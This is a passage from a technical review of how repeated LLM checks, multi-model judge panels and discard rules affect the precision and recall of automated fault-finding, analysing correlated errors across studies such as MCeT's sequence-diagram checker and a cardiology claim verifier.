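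The model also sometimes fails to confirm real findings. Han shows that extra rounds can then lower precision, even if a single round raises it, because they may eventually remove real findings faster than the hallucinated ones that the model reliably confirms. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so it explains how shared errors limit the benefit of repetition but does not measure how large those errors are in practice.

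### Repeated verdicts on static-analysis alerts

Repetition can still work well when most mistakes are not persistent, or when the system treats disagreement as a reason for review. Static-analysis tools search source code for weaknesses without running it, and they often produce more alerts than analysts can read. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, had language models decide whether each alert was a real bug or a false alarm. They reduced mistakes in two ways:

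- The *consistency check* runs the model several times on the same alert and compares the verdicts.
- The *reasoning evaluation* also runs the model several times, then gives it the reasoning from each run and asks it to choose a verdict.

A vote counts only verdicts, while the reasoning evaluation lets a well-argued minority verdict win. The evaluation can still fail in the same way as a vote, because the same model produces the arguments and compares them.

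The models were o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which are mid-sized reasoning models and no longer recent. On three test suites, they reached a recall of at least 98% and a specificity (the share of false alerts correctly dismissed) of at least 94.8%. The consistency check alone achieved these results on Juliet and SV-COMP. On FormAI, Klieber and colleagues combined it with the reasoning evaluation.

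If 50 of 1,000 alerts are real, rates at these limits would leave 49 real bugs and about 49 false alarms. An analyst would then read about 98 alerts instead of 1,000 and miss one real bug.

The recall figure counts a real bug as caught if the tool flags it as needing repair or manual attention. This definition suggests that alerts with inconsistent verdicts go to a person, so the 98% probably includes bugs that the model did not identify by itself. Sending split cases to a person protects recall, whereas a majority vote would drop a real bug whenever most runs dismissed it. However, every false alert sent for review lowers specificity.

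Klieber and colleagues also found that o4-mini could often identify the original Juliet test cases after names and other identifying details had been removed, which suggests that the model had memorized them. They therefore base their claims about new code mainly on FormAI, for which they used their own unpublished labels. A memorized answer would be the same in every run, so the consistency check cannot detect memorization.

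In a separate test, the model wrote a program intended to trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence that the flaw was real. Unlike another vote, this evidence depends on what happens when the code runs, and the model cannot make a nonexistent flaw occur just by repeatedly misreading the code.

### How many votes a panel is worth

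Using several models could in principle remove mistakes that one model makes every time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this works with nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a reference. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct.

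For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one model's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. On MNLI, the average correlation over all pairs was 0.391.

The *effective number of votes* translates this correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* votes each have the same variance and an average correlation of *φ*, the variance of their mean is (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k* times the variance of one vote. For *n* independent votes, the factor would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys:

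*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/*φ*, which is about 2.6 here. The next table shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra votes.

| Votes | *φ* = 0.1 | *φ* = 0.2 | *φ* = 0.391 | *φ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
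| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

To estimate how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated panels in which each model kept its own error pattern but erred independently of the others. The simulation accounted for some items being harder than others, as measured by disagreement among the human labellers.

| Dataset | Majority vote of nine models | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
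|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. It was no better than its best member, although a user would need labelled items to identify that member.

Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it seems. All nine models gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, compared with more than 99.9% expected from independent models with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the simulation predicts fewer than one. About half of the wrong labels on these items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset. In a fault-finding check, these errors would be hallucinated findings shared by many models.

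Giving more weight to the better models hardly helped. Kohli tried methods that learn weights or error rates, including one that used the correct labels. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel. A method that used the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

Ambiguity in the items explains at most part of this result. When an item is ambiguous, the models may have agreed on a defensible answer that most people did not choose. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten human labellers would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these datasets.

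Repeated votes from one model can be worth even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and took majority votes over repeated samples. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the errors of repeated samples correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kish's formula, five samples are worth 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

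The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of the comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting should make a judge worse if it is right less than half the time and its errors are independent. Five independent votes would have lowered this model's accuracy to about 43%. The rise from one vote to five amounts to eight comparisons, so voting probably changed almost nothing. Across all the single-model juries on LLMBar, the formula that assumes independent errors was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the measured correlation was off by 0.8. Juries of different models, all using the same prompt, also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

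### Two verifiers that refuted the same correct claims

These panels chose between fixed labels. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined a task much closer to fault-finding. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared every claim about the guidelines with five passages retrieved from them. Masimov and colleagues ran this claim-by-claim check three times with each of four retrieval set-ups.

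In its first pass, the check refuted 606 claims, counting repeats across runs and set-ups. A manual audit, with a physician confirming the real errors, found that 284 of these claims contradicted the guidelines, a precision of 47%. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the remaining 87 followed another medical source or a different version of a guideline.

A second verifier, GPT-5.4, then judged the same claims with the same prompt and the same passages.

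| Result of the audit | Refuted by the first verifier | Also refuted by the second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 234 | 82% |
| Claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 113 | 48% |
| Other source or version | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| All | 606 | 383 | 63% |

Keeping only the claims that both verifiers refuted would raise precision from 47% to 61% and lose 50 of the 284 real findings (18%). The 113 correct claims that both verifiers refuted would remain as hallucinated findings.

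The two verifiers' errors overlapped strongly. The second verifier refuted only 11 (3.7%) of a sample of 300 claims that the first had accepted. At that rate, it would have refuted about nine of the 235 correct claims if its false alarms had been unrelated to those of the first verifier, but it refuted 113. The second verifier's disagreement was more informative. A physician who reviewed accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found errors in three of the 11 disputed claims, but in only two of 89 that both verifiers had accepted.

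The 113 include repeats of the same claim. The 235 mistaken refutations concern 75 distinct claims, some of which the check refuted in several runs and set-ups, so a few persistent errors may account for much of the total. The cause of the overlap is also uncertain. Both verifiers come from OpenAI, and both saw the same five passages, which could mislead any reader if the passages lacked the relevant context. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers it was judging, which might have made it more lenient towards them, but it still rejected nearly half of the correct claims in dispute.

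In the repeated runs by Masimov and colleagues, requiring two of three runs to agree would have caught fewer errors than a single run. The audit confirmed 59 distinct errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of them, depending on the retrieval set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Based on the published counts, keeping only findings from at least two of the three runs would have caught 27% to 34%. To match claims across runs, the researchers used a program that never merged two claims containing different numbers, and they corrected seven of its matches by hand. The runs apparently started from newly written answers, so some errors may have been absent from some runs, and the figures exaggerate how unstable the check itself was. Even so, a user who wants to find most of the errors should not discard a finding only because it appeared once.

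### Changing the wording, the model or the design

Shared errors limit every form of voting described so far, so the value of another check depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the other checks. The question for cross-checking is whether changing a check's design, such as having it read the whole object instead of going through it piece by piece, reduces shared errors more than changing the prompt or the model.

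Kohli reran all nine models with a rephrased prompt and with the labels in reverse order, and the average correlation between models stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. But each panel used only one wording, so these tests did not measure the effect of mixing wordings within a panel. The results of Ganesh and colleagues suggest that mixing them would prevent many shared mistakes on material like Med-HALT and fewer on material like TruthfulQA.

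Changing the model helps to a limited extent. In Kohli's test, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, partly because the panel was smaller and partly because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. These correlations are lower than those Yang and colleagues found for repeated samples, but the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

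Even a different kind of judge may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors between language models and two decision models from different vendors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even at high reasoning effort. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading by every judge, conventions the rubric did not state, or disagreement among the human raters. The data could not separate these explanations.

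Giving the same verifier different evidence has produced mixed results. In the cardiology study, each of the four retrieval set-ups gave the verifier different passages. Of the distinct claims it refuted under all four set-ups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those it refuted under only one. Requiring refutation under at least three set-ups raised precision from 37% to 51% but kept only 38 of the 59 real errors. The verifier still refuted 18 correct claims under all four set-ups.

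*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) comes closest to measuring a change in method, by comparing language-model judges with running the code. Seven models judged whether programs were correct without running them. Shu replaced one of the seven votes with the result of running about 20% of the available tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the tests' errors had an average correlation of −0.04 with the models' errors, while the models' errors had a correlation of 0.26 with one another. On two sets of simpler problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the tests' errors overlapped with the models' errors at least as much as the models' errors did with one another (0.31 and 0.28), and the effective number of votes did not measurably change.

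Accuracy on the simpler problems still rose by 1.8 percentage points when the replaced vote was chosen at random. One vote can change a majority only when the result is 4 to 3, which happened for 16% of the programs. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 points. Of the panel's 569 wrong decisions, 370 had a wider margin, so a single new vote could not have corrected them. The tests alone were right on 87.6% of the programs, compared with 82.4% for the original panel and 85.6% for the best way of adding the tests as one vote. A more accurate check can lose much of its value when it has only one vote among several weaker ones.

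One of the close votes concerned a correct program that counts the *n*-digit numbers starting or ending with 1. Four of the seven judges rejected it, and one of them derived the formula incorrectly. The program passed the tests, which reversed the decision. The tests succeeded partly because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set of tests, so running some of those tests could never reject a correct program. A language-model check of a different design could still make that mistake.

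A check of a different design should catch some faults that a repeated check misses. Splitting the answer into parts does not reveal omissions, even if the check is repeated or its prompt is given to another model, but splitting the reference does. A different design may not help with hallucinated findings, because both designs may lead a model to misread the same sentence in the same way. Separate accuracy figures for each design cannot settle whether it helps, because they do not show whether the designs make mistakes on the same items.

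No published study appears to have directly tested whether changing a check's design lowers shared error more than changing its model or wording. Such a test would run several checks on the same labelled items and compare pairs that differ only in wording, only in model or only in design. It would report the correlation of false alarms and of missed faults separately, because a change in design could reduce one but not the other.

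## Discarding findings that a more reliable check contradicts

A discard rule ranks checks by reliability and drops a finding when a more reliable check contradicts it, whereas a majority vote gives every check the same weight, even when one is much more accurate than the others. Ahmed and colleagues, at Huawei and McGill University, built a discard rule into MCeT, which they published in August 2025, and counted the real and hallucinated findings with and without it. The rule halved the number of hallucinated findings, but 43% of the findings it dropped were real.

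### Sequence diagrams and the test set

MCeT compares sequence diagrams with the written requirements they should represent. A sequence diagram shows which parts of a system exchange messages, and in what order. Each participant, such as a user or a component, has a vertical line, and each message is a horizontal arrow from the sender's line to the receiver's. Time runs from top to bottom. Boxes around groups of arrows mark alternatives and optional steps.

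The test diagrams come from an earlier study, *Model Generation with LLMs*, in which Abualhaija, Arora and Ferrari (2024) had GPT-3.5 draw sequence diagrams from 28 industrial requirements documents in fields such as railways and healthcare. They also altered some requirements, for example by adding ambiguities or contradictions, which brought the total to 87 variants.

Many of the diagrams left something out or showed it wrongly. The requirements for a computer game specified what should happen when ten sets of player statistics are already stored, but the diagram omitted this case. A system with three redundant branches was supposed to compare each branch with the other two, but its diagram covered only one branch.

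Two of the researchers divided the diagrams between them, scored each one from 1 to 5 on criteria such as completeness and correctness, and wrote down their reasons. Ahmed and colleagues used 76 of the diagrams and treated the reasons for lost points on completeness and correctness as a list of human-reported issues. Their percentages imply that this list has 135 entries, or fewer than two per diagram on average.

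### How MCeT checks a diagram

MCeT splits both the diagram and the requirements into small items. A *diagram-atom* is a single interaction, such as one arrow with its sender, label and receiver. A *requirement-atom* is a self-contained statement from the requirements, such as "Cat shall return the user data to Bob". The procedure is as follows:

1. The holistic check compares the whole diagram with the whole requirements text.
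2. The diagram-atom check compares each diagram-atom with the requirements text, taking the messages just before and after it into account.
3. The requirement-atom check looks for each requirement-atom in the diagram.
4. Each of these three checks runs five times, and MCeT keeps the majority response.
5. MCeT collects all requirement-atoms against which the requirement-atom check reported no fault. These are the clearances.
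6. Two further calls compare the clearances with the findings of the other checks, one call for the holistic findings and one for the diagram-atom findings. The prompt attributes the findings to a "junior engineer" and the clearances to a "senior engineer" with more authority. It tells the model to drop every finding that conflicts with a clearance.
7. The final list combines the findings that survived step 6 with all findings of the requirement-atom check.

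Because the model has examined every requirement-atom individually, MCeT can treat the lack of a reported issue in step 5 as meaning there is none. The job titles in step 6 may make the model more likely to drop findings, but the evaluation did not include a prompt without them.

A clearance from the requirement-atom check can remove another check's finding, but nothing in MCeT can remove the requirement-atom check's own findings.

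### A correct discard and a wrong one

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three participants called Alice, Bob and Cat. Under the requirements, Cat must return the user data to Bob, and Bob must show it to Alice. The diagram has a correct "Return data" message from Cat to Bob, but its "Display data" message runs between Bob and Cat, so Alice never receives anything.

The requirement-atom check reports that the diagram does not show Bob's message to Alice, and it clears every other requirement-atom. The diagram-atom check reports two faults:

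- The "Return data" message should point the other way. This conflicts with the cleared requirement that Cat returns the data to Bob, so MCeT drops the finding, which was a hallucination.
- The "Display data" message between Bob and Cat is not in the requirements. No cleared requirement-atom conflicts with this, so MCeT keeps the finding, which is real.

The final list includes the misdirected message twice, once as a missing message to Alice and once as a message between Bob and Cat that was not required. The results below count findings rather than distinct faults, so a fault listed twice is counted twice.

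The rule failed on a diagram for an online pharmacy. The diagram contains the message "Navigate to the website", but the arrow starts and ends at the patient instead of going to the website. The diagram-atom check reported that the message did not show an interaction with the website. The requirement-atom check found a message whose words matched the statement "The patient navigates to the website on his computer" and reported no problem, so MCeT discarded the correct finding.

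The clearance was correct about the presence of the message but wrong about its receiver. The two checks had effectively tested different things, but the rule treated their results as contradictory. A clearance is strong evidence against a finding such as "the diagram omits this requirement", because the requirement-atom check looks for omissions, but it is weaker evidence against a finding about a detail of the message, which the check may not have covered.

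MCeT can also discard a real finding when the clearance is correct but the model in step 6 wrongly detects a conflict. The published counts do not separate these two kinds of mistake. Some hallucinated findings survive because a finding about several neighbouring messages may concern several requirement-atoms, and MCeT keeps it if no single atom contradicts it.

### How the checks were ranked

The ranking comes from a pilot on 16 diagrams, in which the requirement-atom check had a precision of 0.88, the holistic check 0.72 and the diagram-atom check 0.40. On all 76 diagrams, the figures were 0.86, 0.58 and 0.50. The requirement-atom check was still clearly the most precise, but the gap between the other two fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

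These figures cover only the checks' findings, but the discard rule relies on clearances. In the full test, the requirement-atom check alone found 80 of the 135 human-reported issues (59.3%) and missed the other 55. Ahmed and colleagues did not directly measure how many of the cleared requirement-atoms the diagrams represented correctly.

### Results on 76 diagrams

The main test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for all checks. The last column shows how many of the 135 human-reported issues each output included.

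| Output | Real findings | Hallucinated findings | Precision | Human-reported issues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic check alone | 78 | 56 | 0.58 | 46 (34.1%) |
| Diagram-atom check alone | 254 | 251 | 0.50 | 43 (31.9%) |
| Requirement-atom check alone | 764 | 121 | 0.86 | 80 (59.3%) |
| All three, nothing dropped | 1,096 | 428 | 0.72 | 92 (68.1%) |
| All three, after the discard step | 938 | 217 | 0.81 | 88 (65.2%) |

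For an average diagram, the discard step shortens the list from 20 findings to 15. Hallucinated findings fall from 5.6 to 2.9, and real ones from 14.4 to 12.3.

Some of the holistic check's false findings were that a diagram left out something it contained. For example, it reported that one diagram omitted the need to latch a signal when the pilot is not in control, although the diagram had a message for this. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model overlooks details when the input is long. The diagram and requirements here came to 953 tokens, which is more than twice the average but a very short input for a current model, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

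The diagram-atom check found few of the human-reported issues because, like any check that splits the object, it cannot detect a missing message. For a power-grid diagram, it flagged an existing message for not specifying which information about a generating unit it carried. Only the requirement-atom check detected that the diagram had no assessment of damage to the transmission system.

### Where the gain in precision comes from

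Ahmed and colleagues emphasize that precision rose from 0.58 with the holistic check to 0.81 with the full system, but the discard step is not the main reason. The requirement-atom check alone had a precision of 0.86 and found 34 more human-reported issues than the holistic check, so replacing the holistic check with it would improve precision more than the full system does, without a discard rule.

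The other two checks are still useful because they find additional faults. Together they add 332 real findings and 307 hallucinated ones to those of the requirement-atom check, and cover 12 more human-reported issues. After the discard step, they add 174 real findings and 96 hallucinated ones, and cover eight more human-reported issues. The discard step therefore loses a third of the human-reported issues that only the two weaker checks had found.

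Dropping findings from weak checks, even at random, raises overall precision because a larger share of the remaining findings then comes from the strong check. MCeT dropped 369 of the 639 findings from the two weaker checks. Dropping the same number at random would have left about 140 real and 130 hallucinated findings from these checks and raised overall precision from 0.72 to 0.78. MCeT's actual precision rose to 0.81, so about two thirds of the gain came from dropping so many findings from the weaker checks and one third from choosing which ones to drop. Compared with random dropping, MCeT kept about 34 more real findings and about 34 fewer hallucinated ones.

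### What the discard step removed

The rule performed differently on the two checks it corrected.

| Source of the findings | Real findings dropped | Hallucinated findings dropped | Share of dropped findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic check | 35 of 78 (45%) | 30 of 56 (54%) | 54% |
| Diagram-atom check | 123 of 254 (48%) | 181 of 251 (72%) | 40% |
| Both | 158 of 332 (48%) | 211 of 307 (69%) | 43% |

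For holistic findings, the rule was hardly better than chance. It dropped more real findings than hallucinated ones, and precision rose only from 0.58 to 0.62. This may be because holistic findings often combine several claims. In the power-grid example, one holistic finding was that the diagram lacked details about the initial disturbance, the size of the outage, and the states of the interconnections and generators. A clearance that contradicts one of these claims could lead the model to drop the whole finding. Splitting such findings into separate claims before the discard step might reduce the loss, but the evaluation did not test this.

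The rule worked better on diagram-atom findings, which concern a single message and are easier to compare with a single requirement. Even there, it dropped nearly half of the real findings.

Despite these losses, recall of human-reported issues fell by only three percentage points, from 68.1% to 65.2%, mainly because many findings matched the same issue. Before the discard step, 609 of the real findings matched the 92 human-reported issues that MCeT had found, or nearly seven findings per issue. Human remarks were often broad, such as the complaint that a diagram did not include all the structural elements. An issue counted as found if at least one finding described the same root cause, so MCeT could drop several matching findings without losing the issue.

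Recall of human-reported issues also does not count real faults that the human reviewers did not mention. Of the 158 real findings that MCeT dropped, 96 concerned such faults. The rule dropped 58% of the weaker checks' real findings about unreported faults, compared with 37% of those that matched a human-reported issue. The requirement-atom check may tend to miss the same faults that people overlook. Or some of these findings may be minor points that the raters accepted too generously, so the true loss would be smaller. Which explanation is right, and how many distinct faults disappeared from the final list, cannot be determined from these counts.

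Of the 217 hallucinated findings that remained, 121 came from the requirement-atom check, which the rule never corrects. Vague requirements caused some of these. One document stated that the autopilot should engage only when the pilot selects it, and also that it engages when the pilot selects the engage switch. The diagram correctly represented both statements with one message, but MCeT reported the first as missing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a false finding like this can still draw attention to a problem in the requirements.

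They recommend keeping all findings for safety-critical systems and using the discard step for exploratory work, where false findings are a greater nuisance than missed faults. The counts support this advice, since the dropped findings contained about three real faults for every four hallucinated ones. A reader with time to examine them would find many real problems.

### Results with other models

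Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test with three other models on eight diagrams. To include easy and hard cases, they divided the range of GPT-4o-mini's precision into eight equal parts and picked one diagram at random from each. The human reviewers had reported 14 issues in these diagrams.

| Model | Real findings before and after | Hallucinated findings before and after | Precision before and after | Human-reported issues found before and after |
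|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51, 43 | 46, 32 | 0.53, 0.57 | 10, 10 |
| GPT-4o | 63, 54 | 12, 10 | 0.84, 0.84 | 12, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45, 37 | 25, 15 | 0.64, 0.71 | 10, 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87, 57 | 18, 8 | 0.83, 0.88 | 12, 10 |

With GPT-4o, the rule removed two hallucinated findings but also nine real ones, and precision did not change. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it removed 10 hallucinated findings and 30 real ones.

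Discarding findings made both models' results worse, for somewhat different reasons. DeepSeek-R1's discard step removed a larger share of hallucinated findings (56%) than of real ones (34%), but real findings outnumbered hallucinated ones by almost five to one, so most of what it removed was real. GPT-4o's removed 17% of hallucinated findings and 14% of real ones, which gives no sign that the rule separated the two kinds, although 11 dropped findings are too few for a firm conclusion.

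These runs suggest that the rule becomes less useful as the weaker checks improve, unless the clearances improve as well. The error rates of the two checks determine the break-even point, but the discard step in MCeT does not use those rates.

The discard step takes little compute compared with the checks. With GPT-4o-mini, the three checks together used about 71,000 tokens per diagram, and the discard step added 10,000. With DeepSeek-R1, it added 59,000 to 178,000, and the average time per diagram rose from 55 to 77 minutes.

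### Similar filters in other fields

Other systems also run a second step that can drop findings, and these filters vary in how well they work. We can compare them by dividing the share of real findings a filter keeps by the share of hallucinated findings it keeps. The odds that a finding is real are higher by this factor among the findings the filter keeps. Of the findings from the two weaker checks, MCeT kept 52% of the real ones and 31% of the hallucinated ones, a factor of 1.7.

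The second verifier in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues had almost the same factor, 1.8, but would have discarded far less. Only 22% of the findings it dropped would have been real. It judged each disputed claim directly, whereas MCeT's discard step relies on clearances that the requirement-atom check gave before anyone had raised the specific fault.

*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes a much stronger filter, the verifier in Heimdallr, a tool that looks for flaws in programs running on a blockchain. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the verifier raised precision from 13.8% to 50.9%, which multiplies the odds that a finding is real by about 6. For every model tested, it also lowered the share of known flaws that Heimdallr detected. The paper describes this loss as small and suggests that the rejected real flaws were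 of low severity. When there are six false findings for every real one at the start, even a fairly imprecise filter can remove far more false findings than real ones.

A cautious filter discards few true findings but may also leave most of the false ones. *MEvince* (2026) identifies the attack techniques described in reports about malicious software. Its verifier removed 28 claims, of which only three (11%) were true. Average precision rose only from 0.366 to 0.384, because most of the false claims remained. In one case, the system had classified a data theft as using an alternative transfer protocol, although the report did not name a protocol. The verifier rejected the claim because this technique had been a low-scoring candidate with no matching concepts.

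Removing false findings one by one does not always improve the verdict on the whole document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a filter for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. When a judge reported that a note omitted a fact, a second call searched the note for that fact and had to quote any passage that contained it. The second call overturned 79 of 299 reported omissions. Yet the system detected 18.3% of the notes that had a planted omission when it used this step and 17.6% when it did not, and a measure of how well it separated complete from incomplete notes fell slightly, from 0.763 to 0.752. The extra calls made up 32% of the pipeline's cost per note. MCeT's evaluation counts individual findings, so it would not show whether discarding some of them helps someone who uses the list to accept or reject a diagram.

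These systems differ in their tasks, models and ways of counting, so the factors cannot be used to rank their designs. None of the comparisons changes only the rule for dropping findings.

### Limits of the test and the lack of replications

Two of MCeT's authors judged whether its findings were real. They rated the pilot findings independently, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.79. After settling their disagreements, they divided the remaining findings, so only one person judged each of those. If the raters were too generous towards their own tool, all the precision figures are too high. Generous ratings could also make the discard step look worse than it is, because some of the discarded findings they rated as real would be hallucinations.

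The final test set of 76 diagrams included the 16 pilot diagrams, so about a fifth of the test data had already influenced the ranking of the checks. This probably matters little for the requirement-atom check, whose precision was almost the same in the pilot and the full test, but a separate test set would have been cleaner. The diagrams are also not independent of one another. Two of the 28 requirements documents account for 22 of the original 87 variants, so a mistake the model makes on one of these documents can recur many times in the results.

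The diagrams also contained many faults. Even for requirements without deliberate defects, the human reviewers rated GPT-3.5's diagrams an average of only 3.2 out of 5 for correctness and 3.6 for completeness. If the diagrams had fewer faults and the checks' error rates stayed the same, the discard rule would drop fewer real findings for each hallucinated one. Newer models draw better diagrams and check them more accurately, so both the number of faults and the error rates would change. All four models in the test date from 2024 or January 2025, so the counts do not show how the rule would perform today.

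No independent replication of MCeT appears to exist. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) review 34 studies, including MCeT, in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* and class MCeT's results as neither strong nor weak. They mention no replication and call for new tests of existing tools with current models. Research on checking diagrams is scarce. Rahmanian, Sami and Yu (2026) reviewed 64 studies from 2023 to 2025 in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* and placed only five under diagram evaluation. Most of the 64 studies used their own datasets, which makes results hard to compare.

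The closest follow-up shares one author with MCeT but has no discard step. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment*, Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on state machines, which are diagrams of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew diagrams for nine problems from a university course. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each graded the diagrams against a list of the elements in an expert's solution. This resembles MCeT's requirement-atom check, except that the models also had a reference diagram and graded all elements in one call.

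Human raters gave each element full, half or no credit. The table shows how often each model gave the same grade, and how often it gave no credit where the raters gave half.

| Model | Agreed on full credit | Agreed on no credit | Gave no credit instead of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 83.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | over 85% | 66.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | over 85% | 86.9% | 63.9% |

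The models were mostly too strict. When GPT-5.5 disagreed with a human grade of no credit, it usually gave half credit, which still indicates a fault. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that users can generally trust a full grade but should have a person check a grade of zero on the more complex elements, such as actions and conditions. If the same holds for requirement-atoms, a current model's clearances would be a better basis for dropping findings than GPT-4o-mini's were. The requirement-atom check's own findings would still need review, but MCeT passes them all on unchecked.

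## When overruling the less reliable check is the right decision

When a more reliable check contradicts a finding, the finding is less likely to be real, but it may still be likely enough to keep. Whether to drop it depends on how often the more reliable check contradicts real findings and hallucinated ones, what share of the findings were real to begin with, and how much harm comes from dropping a real finding or keeping a hallucinated one.

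### How a clearance changes the odds

Suppose a weaker check returns *R* real findings and *H* hallucinated ones. The discard rule drops a share *a* of the real findings and a share *b* of the hallucinated ones because a stronger check has cleared the items concerned. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a surviving finding is real are

(*R*/*H*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*),

and the odds that a dropped finding is real are

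(*R*/*H*) × *a*/*b*.

The precision of the weaker check's findings therefore rises only if *b* is greater than *a*. If the two shares are equal, the rule does no better than dropping findings at random.

For MCeT's two weaker checks, *a* was 0.48 and *b* was 0.69. The odds that a surviving finding was real rose by a factor of 1.68, which raised precision from 52% to 64%. The chance that a dropped finding was real fell only from 52% to 43%. Any clearance better than chance raises precision, so higher precision alone does not show that dropping the findings was right.

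### The clearing check's miss rate

If the stronger check examines every item and the system matches its clearances to findings without error, *a* is the stronger check's miss rate and *b* is one minus its false-alarm rate, both for the items the weaker check reported. The stronger check's precision appears in neither formula because it describes the items the stronger check reported, while the discard rule acts on the items it cleared.

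The next table applies the formulas to three models from earlier sections and to MCeT. The first three rows assume that the clearing check's errors are independent of the weaker check's. The MCeT row uses the counts of findings that its rule dropped.

| Clearing check | Precision of its own findings | Real findings dropped (*a*) | Hallucinated findings dropped (*b*) | Change in odds if the finding survives | Change in odds if the check clears the item |
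|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on hardware modules | 63% | 1.8% | 41% | × 1.7 | × 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on hardware modules | 98% | 3.5% | 98% | × 55 | × 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Django patches | 94% | 45% | 94% | × 9.5 | × 0.48 |
| Requirement-atom check in MCeT | 86% | 48% | 69% | × 1.7 | × 0.69 |

Discarding the findings that GPT-4.1 clears would improve the odds that a remaining finding is real by about the same factor as MCeT's clearances did. It would remove 1.8% of the real findings instead of 48%, even though GPT-4.1 would rank last by precision.

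Both *a* and *b* will often be lower than the check's overall error rates suggest. A fault that one check has found tends to be easier for another to detect, which lowers *a*, and an item that one check has misread is easier for another to misread, which lowers *b*.

GPT-4.1's main weakness as a clearing check is that it clears only 41% of the sound modules, but a change to the prompt can improve this. Mahmud found that its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly through fewer false alarms, when the prompt told it to trace the logic step by step and give its reasons before its verdict. In a test on three models, asking for the reasons first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even without the instruction to trace the logic. That instruction alone, with the verdict still first, lowered accuracy by about one point.

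### Silence and explicit refutation

The discard rule can act only on items that the stronger check has examined. Suppose the stronger check has a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If it examines everything, the odds that a surviving finding is real rise by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. If it examines only half of the items and the rule ignores the rest, the share of real findings discarded (*a*) falls to 0.1, the share of hallucinated findings discarded (*b*) falls to 0.45, and the odds rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.55 ≈ 1.6. The rule removes fewer hallucinated findings, but a discarded finding is just as likely to be hallucinated as before, because *a*/*b* is still 0.22.

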